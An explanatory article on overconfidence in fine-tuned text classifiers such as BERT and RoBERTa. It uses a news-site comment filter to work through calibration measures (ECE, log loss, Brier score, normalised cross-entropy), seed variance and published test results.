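# Overconfidence in fine-tuned text classifiers: extreme probabilities, ensembles and calibration

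## What a text classifier's probability is, and when it is overconfident

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Many classifiers also give a probability for each class. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain that this is useful because a later step in the system can still weigh a probability, whereas with only a label, the decision has already been made.

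Classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model often give probabilities near 0% or 100%. They are accurate enough to justify such probabilities on some tasks but not on others, and the probabilities alone don't show which. Suppose a news site uses a filter that classifies reader comments as abusive or acceptable and gives each one a probability of being abusive. The site publishes comments below 5%, blocks those above 95% and sends the rest to human reviewers. If few comments fall between the two limits, the reviewers have little to do, but this is only a benefit if the filter is rarely wrong.

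### From language model to classifier

A developer builds such a filter in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict missing words from their surroundings, using a very large body of text that needs no labels. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same network further on a much smaller set of texts that people have labelled, in this case comments marked abusive or acceptable. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained a network called BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning it for each of their test tasks took at most an hour on a single Google AI processor.

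BERT is eight years old and far weaker than current language models, but researchers still fine-tune it for moderation. Cost is one reason to prefer small models. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) notes that platforms have billions of items to judge, which makes running a frontier model on every post uneconomical.

There are two ways to get class probabilities from a pre-trained model. One is to add a new output layer. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller of its two versions), and the new layer multiplies these by one set of weights per class to produce a score for each class. For the comment filter, this adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million that pre-training has already set. Devlin and colleagues trained all these weights together on the labelled texts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe a practice in which the developer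 trains the new layer and changes the rest of the network little or not at all.

The other way uses the words the model already has. A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer writes a prompt that contains the comment and asks for a label, then reads off the probability of each permitted label. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each label's name, then dividing each product by the sum of the products for all permitted labels. If the model gives "abusive" 3% and "acceptable" 1%, and spreads the other 96% over words that are not labels, the filter's probabilities are 75% and 25%.

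Some safety filters work this way. Yadav tested five "guard" models, which are language models built to detect harmful text, and calculated the probability of harm from the probabilities of their yes and no tokens. Developers can also fine-tune a generative model for the task, commonly with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Estienne and colleagues found that fine-tuning with LoRA gave good decisions but overconfident probabilities.

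### Logits, probabilities and log loss

By either route the model first computes raw scores, or logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. With two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. With K classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into K probabilities that add up to 1:

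p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

For two classes, the softmax probability of the first class equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other class's logit. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute the probability of the first label for language models that answer with one of two label tokens.

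| Logit | Odds | Probability | Errors to expect in 10,000 such predictions, if the probability is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 2,689 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 474 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 67 |
| 8 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% | 3 |

Negative logits mirror these values, so a logit of −3 means 4.7%. The news site's review band, from 5% to 95%, covers only the logits between −2.94 and 2.94. Outside this band, a small change in probability can mean a large change in the expected number of errors. Between logits of 5 and 8, the probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the expected number of errors falls by a factor of 20.

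Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the log loss, which for a single text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review that a classifier rates 70% likely to be positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The loss is zero when the true class is given a probability of 100%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result that this loss, which they call negative log likelihood, has its lowest expected value only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones, so in principle the training objective favours correct probabilities over high ones.

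### Extreme and overconfident are different things

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. In a two-class task confidence cannot fall below 50%: a comment with a 3% probability of being abusive is one that the filter classes as acceptable, with 97% confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, to take the example of Guo and colleagues, 80 should be correct. Their formal condition is

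P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is on average higher than its accuracy.

Extremeness is the distance of a two-class probability from 50%. You can calculate it from the classifier's output alone, but to detect overconfidence you have to compare the output with the true labels.

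Suppose two filters each classify 10,000 comments, always with 99% confidence. The first makes 100 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. Their probabilities are equally extreme, but the first filter is calibrated, and moving its probabilities toward 50% would make them worse. The second is right only 90% of the time, so it is overconfident by nine percentage points. Very high confidence is justified on some tasks. During pre-training, BERT learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text, and Devlin and colleagues report that it was right 97% to 98% of the time, so an average confidence of 97% on that task would not be overconfident.

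A classifier can be overconfident without giving extreme probabilities. A filter that gives 70% and is right 55% of the time is further off than the second filter above, even though its output looks cautious.

Averages can also hide overconfidence when one class is rare, as abuse usually is. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) report that roughly 2.5% of comments are toxic in Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments from English-language news sites. At that rate, 10,000 comments include 250 abusive ones. Suppose the filter blocks 200 comments at 98% confidence, of which only 120 are abusive, and publishes the other 9,800 at 98.7% confidence. Its average confidence is 98.7% and its accuracy is 97.9%, a gap of less than one point. Among the blocked comments, where every mistake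 affects someone who wrote nothing abusive, accuracy is only 60%, a gap of 38 points.

Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A filter that ignores the text and gives every comment a 2.5% probability of being abusive is perfectly calibrated, since 2.5% of the comments are abusive. Its probabilities are also extreme, but it cannot tell one comment from another. Plaud and colleagues therefore warn that a forecast of the base rate (the overall frequency of the class) can be calibrated and carry no information. Estienne and colleagues divide a classifier's log loss by the log loss of always predicting the base rates, so a value of 1 means the classifier's probabilities are no better than the base rates. Before any fine-tuning, a small Llama model scored above 1, worse than the base rates, on most of their five tasks, even though its decisions were better than chance.

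All these definitions assume that a comment has a true label, but people often disagree about whether a comment is abusive. Yadav ran a cheap commercial model, not fine-tuned for the task, on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments and compared its probabilities with the share of raters who had called each comment toxic. Where the model gave 97%, an average of 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. How bad that is depends on what the probability is supposed to predict. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a filter that gives 99% is right about the majority label but far too high as an estimate of the share of raters.

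Kivlichan and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is that raters may understand a comment or their guidelines differently, which no amount of training data can fix. The second is that a comment may contain something the training data did not cover, such as a new word or a misspelling, and more data helps with this. A single probability reflects both sources, so a site should decide which labels its filter is meant to match before calling the filter overconfident.

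### What an empty middle costs the comment filter

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, built a filter much like the news site's. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to detect hate speech, then looked for the two probability limits that would send the fewest posts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The resulting review band ran from 3.1% to 80%, so a post scored at 4% goes to a reviewer, even though most readers would take that score to mean the post is almost certainly harmless. On clean English test posts, the filter sent 13.8% to reviewers, let through 4.0% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones.

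Kivlichan and colleagues dispense with fixed limits. They rank comments by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, and send reviewers as many from the top of the list as they have time for. Across a range of models and review capacities this beat the common practice of sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores. On the simplifying assumption that reviewers never err, they also derive what review is worth:

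combined accuracy = filter's accuracy + (share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the filter had wrong)

If only 100 of 10,000 comments score between 5% and 95%, then by this formula the news site's reviewers can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the filter got all 100 wrong. That is acceptable for a filter with 99% accuracy, because there is little left to correct. A filter with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes, and at least 900 of them never reach the reviewers.

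The site could instead rank comments by how close their scores are to 50% and send the closest ones for review, even if those scores are far from 50%. This still works fairly well if the scores are in the right order, since a comment at 99.3% comes before one at 99.97%. But the site can't use overconfident scores to decide where to stop, because they don't reliably indicate how many mistakes remain further down the list.

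It also loses a means of acting on its own priorities. Yadav gives the threshold at which a calibrated classifier should start to remove comments, when there is no reviewer to ask, as

t* = C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp),

where C_fp is the cost of removing a harmless comment and C_fn the cost of leaving an abusive one up. A site that considers the second mistake four times as bad should remove everything above 20%. A site with the opposite view should start at 80%. If nearly all scores sit at the two ends, both sites remove nearly the same comments, and their disagreement about which harm is worse has almost no effect on what appears. Where the comments really are clear-cut, nothing is lost. Where the doubt was real and the scores have hidden it, the filter has in effect made the choice for them.

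### Ensembles and seeds

A developer can train several classifiers and combine their predictions, usually by averaging their probabilities. The group is called an ensemble, and each classifier in it is a member. If three members give a comment probabilities of 99%, 96% and 60%, the ensemble gives it 85%. Kivlichan and colleagues tested an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten BERT models.

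The members of an ensemble must differ, and the easiest way to arrange this is to change the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In fine-tuning, these choices include the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the labelled texts. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times from the same pre-trained weights, varying both choices, and kept the best run. An ensemble would instead keep all the runs and average their predictions. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, averaged the test results of five runs, not their predictions, to get steadier measurements of a typical single model.

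Seed variance is how much the prediction for one text varies between runs that differ only in the seed. For example, a comment might get 30% with one seed and go to a reviewer, but get 97% with another and be blocked outright, even though the comment, the labels and the pre-trained model are the same.

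## How extremeness, calibration and variation between runs are measured

Suppose the news site tests its filter on 1,000 held-out comments, which are labelled comments it did not use for training. The filter classifies 900 of them with 99% confidence and gets 93% of those right. It classifies the other 100 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Real classifiers produce many more confidence values, but with only two, you can work out the main measures by hand.

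### Extremeness

A confidence histogram shows how many predictions fall into each range of confidence. For this filter, it has a bar of 900 predictions at 99% and a bar of 100 at 70%. The mean distance from 50% summarizes the histogram in one number. Here it is 46.1 points, because 900 predictions lie 49 points away and 100 lie 20 points away. The share of predictions above 95% or below 5% is 90%, which is also the share of the news site's comments that no reviewer sees.

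Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For two classes it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.693 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The filter's average is 0.11. Entropy separates probabilities that look almost the same as percentages: it is 0.056 at 99% and 0.003 at 99.97%. It also works with more than two classes, where you add up −p ln p over all of them.

The site can track these measures on live comments, which have no labels. If the share of predictions above 95% jumps after the site retrains the filter, the new version may be more accurate or merely more overconfident.

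The word "sharpness" has two meanings in these papers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) uses it to mean extremeness, or how much probabilities crowd toward 0 and 1. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean how far the observed frequencies behind the predictions differ from the base rate, which you can't calculate without labels. A filter that gives 99% or 1% at random is very sharp by the first definition but has no sharpness by the second.

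### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, you sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The example filter has two points, at (99%, 93%) and (70%, 65%), both below the diagonal. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against plotting a point at the centre of its bin, as some authors do. The centre of a bin from 90% to 100% is 95%, so the filter would seem overconfident by two percentage points on the 900 comments, when the true figure is six.

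The simplest number to take from the diagram is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. The filter's mean confidence is 96.1% and its accuracy is 90.2%, so it is overconfident by 5.9 points. You can also calculate the gap at a single level of confidence, as *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) does. If a classifier is overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, the two offset each other in the overall gap.

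Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by ignoring the sign of each bin's gap:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For the filter this is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.059, the same as the signed gap, because both groups are overconfident. If the 100 less certain comments had been right 85% of the time instead of 65%, the signed gap would have fallen to 0.039 and the ECE would have risen to 0.069. A high ECE is therefore not evidence of overconfidence until you know the direction of the gaps.

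With two classes, predictions can be binned by confidence or by the probability of one fixed class. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, define the two-class ECE on the probability of one fixed class, and note that some authors use confidence instead. The choice matters when one class is rare, as with the filter that blocked 200 of 10,000 comments at 98% confidence and was right about only 120 of them. Binning by confidence puts the blocked comments in the same bin as the 9,800 published ones, which hides the miscalibration. Binning by the probability of abuse gives the blocked comments their own point on the diagram, 38 percentage points below the diagonal. The ECE is still only 0.008, because those comments are 2% of the total. Maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, would be 0.38. Lane warns that on small test sets this measure depends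 heavily on where the bins lie.

### Where ECE fails

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. For example, a model might classify 500 comments in a bin with 99% confidence, 93% of them correctly, and another 500 with 91% confidence, 97% of them correctly. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is six points too high in the first group and six points too low in the second. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation, along with sampling error, as a weakness of the binned estimate.

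This is a particular problem for classifiers with extreme probabilities, because nearly all their predictions fall in the top bin. Nixon and colleagues observe that with 10 to 20 bins of equal width, one or two typically contribute most of the ECE. A top bin from 90% to 100% groups a prediction of 91% with one of 99.97%, although the first should be wrong 300 times as often. If every prediction is in that bin, the ECE is just the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy.

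Changing the number of bins can reverse a comparison between models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of several versions of one image classifier with 5 bins and with 2,000. The more accurate versions seemed better calibrated with one setting and worse with the other. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out that small changes in a model's predictions can also make the ECE jump, because a tiny change in a probability can move it into a different bin.

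Small samples push ECE upward. If a bin contains 20 comments at a perfectly calibrated 70%, you expect 14 to be right, but by chance the bin's accuracy will miss 70% by about eight points on average. Since ECE takes absolute values, these misses add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions each time and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. They found the bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the amount of overestimation can differ between models, so comparing two models does not remove it.

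The bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three methods of post-hoc calibration, which adjust a trained classifier's outputs without changing its weights. ECE selected the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three of the ten classifiers. A modified version did so for seven. It gives each bin the same number of predictions and uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Bins with equal numbers of predictions also help with crowding, because they are narrower where predictions are dense.

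ECE can also be lower for a less informative classifier. Lu and colleagues imagine texts whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One classifier outputs each text's exact probability, and another always outputs 50%. Both are calibrated, but the exact classifier's predictions are spread over m bins with few texts in each, while the other's all fall in one large bin with little sampling error. The exact classifier's ECE is therefore larger by a factor of roughly √m, or nearly four with 15 bins. Lu and colleagues propose squaring the total error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. The expected result is then a penalty for wrong probabilities plus a chance component that doesn't depend on the classifier's outputs, so outputting wrong probabilities can't improve the expected score.

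### Low ECE and shortcut cues

Even a correctly measured low ECE shows good calibration only on texts like those in the test set. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned five language models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks and checked which words each prediction depended on. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if the three words that influenced it most were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions were shortcut-cued. One such shortcut led a model to classify an article about US diplomacy with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news.

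This does not prove that the models had learned bad rules, because the method counts "President" as a shortcut even though it is a reasonable clue that an article is about world news. The comparison between tasks is even weaker. Bihani and Rayz report an ECE of 0.47 for a model that sorted film reviews into two classes with an F1 score (a measure of correct decisions) of about 95%. Confidence can't fall below 50% with two classes, so an ECE that large is hard to reconcile with such good decisions. The AG News result still shows that a classifier can have a very low ECE while relying on words that may stop being good clues when the news changes.

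### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the true label. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a higher expected penalty. Log loss and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes) are strictly proper. As an example, the table gives the average penalty for various confidences the filter could have stated on the 900 comments that it gets right 93% of the time.

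| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| 93% | 93% | 0.254 | 0.065 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.332 | 0.069 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 0.484 | 0.070 |
| 100% | 93% | infinite | 0.070 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at a confidence of 93%, but log loss penalizes extreme overconfidence much more. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the log loss by almost half and hardly changes the Brier score.

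Ferrer and Ramos explain that log loss averages the penalties for a user's decisions equally over all the thresholds the user might set, whereas the Brier score gives little weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. They recommend log loss for high-stakes uses, where those thresholds matter, and Estienne and colleagues prefer it for the same reason. Lane points out that log loss is so severe that a single mislabeled text can dominate the result. This is a concern for abuse detection, where raters often disagree, so a site with unreliable labels has good reason to calculate both scores.

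### What rescaling can and cannot remove

If the filter stated 93% instead of 99%, and 65% instead of 70%, it would make the same decisions with better probabilities. Its log loss over all 1,000 comments would fall from 0.364 to 0.293. The difference of 0.071 is the calibration part of the loss. The remaining 0.293 is the refinement part: even with the right probabilities, the filter can't tell which 7% of its most confident decisions are wrong. Berta and colleagues define the two parts in this way for any proper scoring rule:

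calibration error = loss(f) − min_g loss(g(f))
refinement error = min_g loss(g(f)),

where f is the classifier and g is any function that replaces its outputs with other probabilities. To lower the refinement error you need a classifier that separates the classes better.

The share of the loss due to calibration depends on which score is used. For the example filter, calibration accounts for about a fifth of the log loss but only 4% of the Brier score (0.0035 of 0.0848). The calibration part of the Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so a six-point gap adds 0.0036 whether the stated probability is 99% or 60%. Log loss penalizes the same gap far more at 99%.

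Refinement is itself the uncertainty of the labels minus the classifier's resolution. Resolution measures how far the observed label frequencies at each predicted probability are from the base rate. In Lane's example, half the texts belong to each class. A classifier that always gives 50% is calibrated, but it has no resolution and a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated classifier that gives 80% and 20% equally often has a resolution of 0.09 and a score of 0.16.

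On real data, classifiers rarely give two texts the same probability, so a sufficiently flexible function g could map every output to the correct label and bring the loss to zero. All of the original loss would then appear to be calibration error. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes this problem and two ways to avoid it. One is to sort the predictions into bins, and the other is to use isotonic regression, which restricts g to functions that never decrease. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. Ferrer and Ramos recommend fitting g on data separate from the test set and reporting how much the loss falls, a measure they call calibration loss. If g is badly chosen, calibration loss understates the true calibration error, but it still shows how much the developer would gain by using that correction.

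Fitting a temperature also makes comparisons between methods fairer. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues found that changing the temperature could change the ranking of several methods for building ensembles of image classifiers, so they compare log losses only at each method's best temperature. When they have no spare labelled data, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on each half and measure the loss on the other, then average the results over five random splits.

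### Normalised cross-entropy

A log loss of 0.364 is hard to judge on its own, since the result depends on how common each class is. The ratio that Estienne and colleagues use, normalised cross-entropy (NCE), corrects for this:

NCE = log loss / (−Σ_k π_k ln π_k),

where π_k is the share of texts in class k. The denominator is the log loss of always stating the base rates, so a useful classifier scores below 1.0.

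Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comments are abusive. Giving every comment a 10% probability of abuse yields a log loss of 0.325, so the filter's NCE is 1.12. Its probabilities are therefore worse than using the base rate for every comment, even though its accuracy of 90.2% is slightly higher than the 90% you would get by calling everything acceptable. Correcting the probabilities to 93% and 65% lowers the NCE to 0.90. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that a classifier with an NCE above 1.0 should be recalibrated or replaced with the base rates. If half the comments were abusive, the same uncorrected log loss would give an NCE of 0.52.

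### Whether to report ECE at all

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should not be used to choose between classifiers. They note that a somewhat overconfident classifier can be far more useful than a calibrated one that always predicts the base rate. If one classifier has the lower ECE and another the lower error rate, those two measures can't determine which has better probabilities, but a proper scoring rule can. Estienne and colleagues point to published results on a question-answering task in which several calibration methods improved the ECE of a language model's confidence but worsened its Brier score. The methods had reduced the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Estienne and colleagues would choose the original probabilities, and in their own study they report ECE only in an appendix.

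Nixon and colleagues argue for measuring calibration separately from the total score, because developers already train classifiers with a proper scoring rule and often still get uncalibrated probabilities. The total score does not show what went wrong. A classifier with a log loss of 0.36 may be overconfident, in which case rescaling will help, or it may be calibrated but unable to tell the classes apart, in which case rescaling won't help.

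Ferrer and Ramos also accept calibration measures as a diagnostic tool during development, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Their case is convincing for choosing a classifier, but log loss alone can't show whether a classifier is overconfident, because overconfidence is a matter of calibration. You also need the signed gap and a reliability diagram, and the fall in log loss after recalibration shows how much the problem matters. ECE adds little to these, but it is useful for comparison with older studies if the bins and sample size are stated.

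### Variation between runs

The measures so far describe one trained classifier, but measuring seed variance requires several training runs. Suppose five runs give a comment a 97%, 92%, 88%, 63% and 30% probability of being abusive. The mean is 74%, and the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 25 points. Four runs label the comment abusive and one does not, so the labels differ in four of the ten possible pairs of runs.

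Measuring the standard deviation in percentage points can make extreme classifiers look more stable than they are. If one run gives 97% and another 99.9%, the probabilities differ by less than three points, but the odds differ by a factor of 31. The standard deviation of the logits reflects this larger difference. Counting label flips includes a change from 49% to 51% but misses the much larger change from 51% to 99%. For the news site, the most useful measure is the number of comments that move between publication, review and blocking.

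Variation in accuracy between runs is easier to report than disagreement on individual examples, but much less informative. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds on each of twelve tasks and compared all 45 pairs of runs for each model and task. On one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, RoBERTa-large's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, but two runs disagreed on almost 20% of the examples on average. Using LoRA with a larger model made accuracy vary less on most tasks, without a matching improvement in the consistency of individual predictions.

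Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, explains how accuracy can stay steady while individual predictions change. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, varying only the seed, and found that a run's error on one image was almost independent of its errors on others. For example, 36% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. Over a test set of 10,000 images, such differences mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points. The seeds that did best on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half, so their high scores were due to chance. The same was true of fine-tuning the smaller BERT, but with the larger BERT some runs really were better than others.

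Seed variance can also expose overconfidence without labels. If two runs give the same comment 97% and 3%, at least one of them is off by at least 47 points, whatever the true probability is. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that their probabilities are accurate, because runs trained on the same comments can learn the same mistake.

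## How overconfident fine-tuned classifiers have proved to be in tests

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most ten percentage points. Some fine-tuned classifiers have come close to this maximum in tests, and others have stayed far below it. The results depend on where the test texts come from, how many labelled texts the developer had and how the training went.

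### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and unfamiliar texts

In 2020, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training, on three tasks. The inference task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paraphrase task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The commonsense task was to pick the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. Each task had an in-domain test set, from the same source as the training texts, and an out-of-domain one from a different source. For example, the out-of-domain paraphrase test used pairs of tweets.

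| Task | Test set | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE (points) | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | in-domain | 90.0% | 2.5 | 91.2% | 1.9 |
| Inference | out-of-domain | 73.5% | 7.0 | 78.8% | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase | in-domain | 90.3% | 2.7 | 91.1% | 2.3 |
| Paraphrase | out-of-domain | 87.6% | 8.5 | 86.7% | 9.6 |
| Commonsense | in-domain | 79.4% | 2.5 | 82.5% | 1.8 |
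| Commonsense | out-of-domain | 34.5% | 12.6 | 41.7% | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that both models are calibrated in-domain without any correction, which is fair, since the ECE was below three points on tasks with error rates between 9% and 21%. The ECE was always higher out-of-domain, but the pre-trained models still did better on two of the three tasks than two older networks without pre-training. One of the older networks had an ECE of 40 points on the commonsense task.

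The results on the tweets show how easily a developer could miss the problem. BERT's accuracy there was less than three percentage points lower than on the Quora questions, but its ECE was three times as high, about two-thirds of the highest that overconfidence could produce at that accuracy. The best temperature for BERT was 1.34 on the Quora questions, which turns a probability of 99% into 97%, and 2.91 on the tweets, which turns 99% into 83%.

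On the out-of-domain commonsense test, BERT was overconfident, but its average confidence was not extreme. It answered correctly for 34.5% of the passages, compared with 25% for guessing. Its ECE was 12.6 points, so its average confidence was at most about 47%.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, made a much larger comparison, with 120 combinations of pre-trained model, model size, training loss and method of estimating uncertainty. They tested sentiment classification as well as inference and commonsense reasoning. All five of their pre-trained models were less well calibrated out-of-domain. BERT, which was pre-trained on less text than the other four, had the highest in-domain ECE. ELECTRA, which is pre-trained to detect words that another model has replaced, had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE on every task and made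 the fewest errors.

Of the four uncertainty methods, temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and then an ensemble of five models. The fourth, a probabilistic final layer, made calibration worse. Xiao and colleagues compared training losses only on the smaller BERT, and they recommend focal loss, which puts more weight on texts the model gets wrong.

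### Small training sets and training recipes

*An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2021) reported worse calibration for RoBERTa. The model's ECE averaged 5.8 points in-domain and 19.3 points out-of-domain on classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

Their tests were harder in several ways. Some GLUE tasks have only a few thousand training texts, and each counts as much in the average as a task with hundreds of thousands. The small tasks also have few test texts, which pushes ECE upward. For the out-of-domain tests, the researchers trained a model on one task and tested it on a related one. For example, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

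*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) reports results on individual GLUE tasks for RoBERTa with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The figures after ± show the variation between runs.

| Task | Training texts | ECE, full fine-tuning (points) | ECE, LoRA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 10.4 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English) | 8,500 | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 12.0 ± 2.5 |
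| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 105,000 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |

With full fine-tuning, the ECE is above ten points on the three tasks with the fewest training texts and below eight on the other two. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a larger model, the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. Of six reasoning tasks, the one with the smallest training set was the most prone to overconfidence. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, and confidence can exceed accuracy by more on a harder task. Isolating the effect of data size would require training on different numbers of texts from the same task.

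A large training set does not guarantee calibration either. After full fine-tuning on QNLI, RoBERTa was right 92.6% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 7.4 points. Its ECE was 7.2 points. If all of that was overconfidence, its average confidence was 99.8%. The Brier score supports this. Trojan and Gebala, who sum the squared errors for both classes, report a score of 0.145, while a classifier with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would score 0.147.

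Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa had a similar accuracy on the Quora questions, 91.1%, but its ECE was only about a quarter of the maximum. Since the error rates are so close, the most likely explanation for the lower ECE is the training setup, which includes the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training texts).

The evidence on how the number of epochs affects confidence is indirect. In *Learning Shortcuts*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) cite research in which pre-trained language models became more confident during training whether or not their predictions were right. This is plausible because a model can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident on training texts it already classifies correctly. Xiao and colleagues trained for up to five epochs with early stopping, which ends training when results on separate validation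 texts stop improving. A developer who always trains for a fixed number of epochs may get more extreme probabilities from the same model and texts.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Trojan and Gebala found no consistent calibration advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights. In the table, LoRA has the lower ECE on three tasks and the higher on two, but the difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on QNLI. LoRA was also better calibrated on MNLI, an inference task with 393,000 training texts. With both methods, the predictions clustered near 0% and 100%.

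In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) found a much larger difference, with average confidence of 96% after full fine-tuning and 76% after LoRA. Steele trained RoBERTa for an inference task on about 21,000 sentence pairs, including 1,200 with labels from 100 people each. However, Steele used the same learning rate for both methods, and developers usually give LoRA a higher one, so the LoRA model may simply have learned less.

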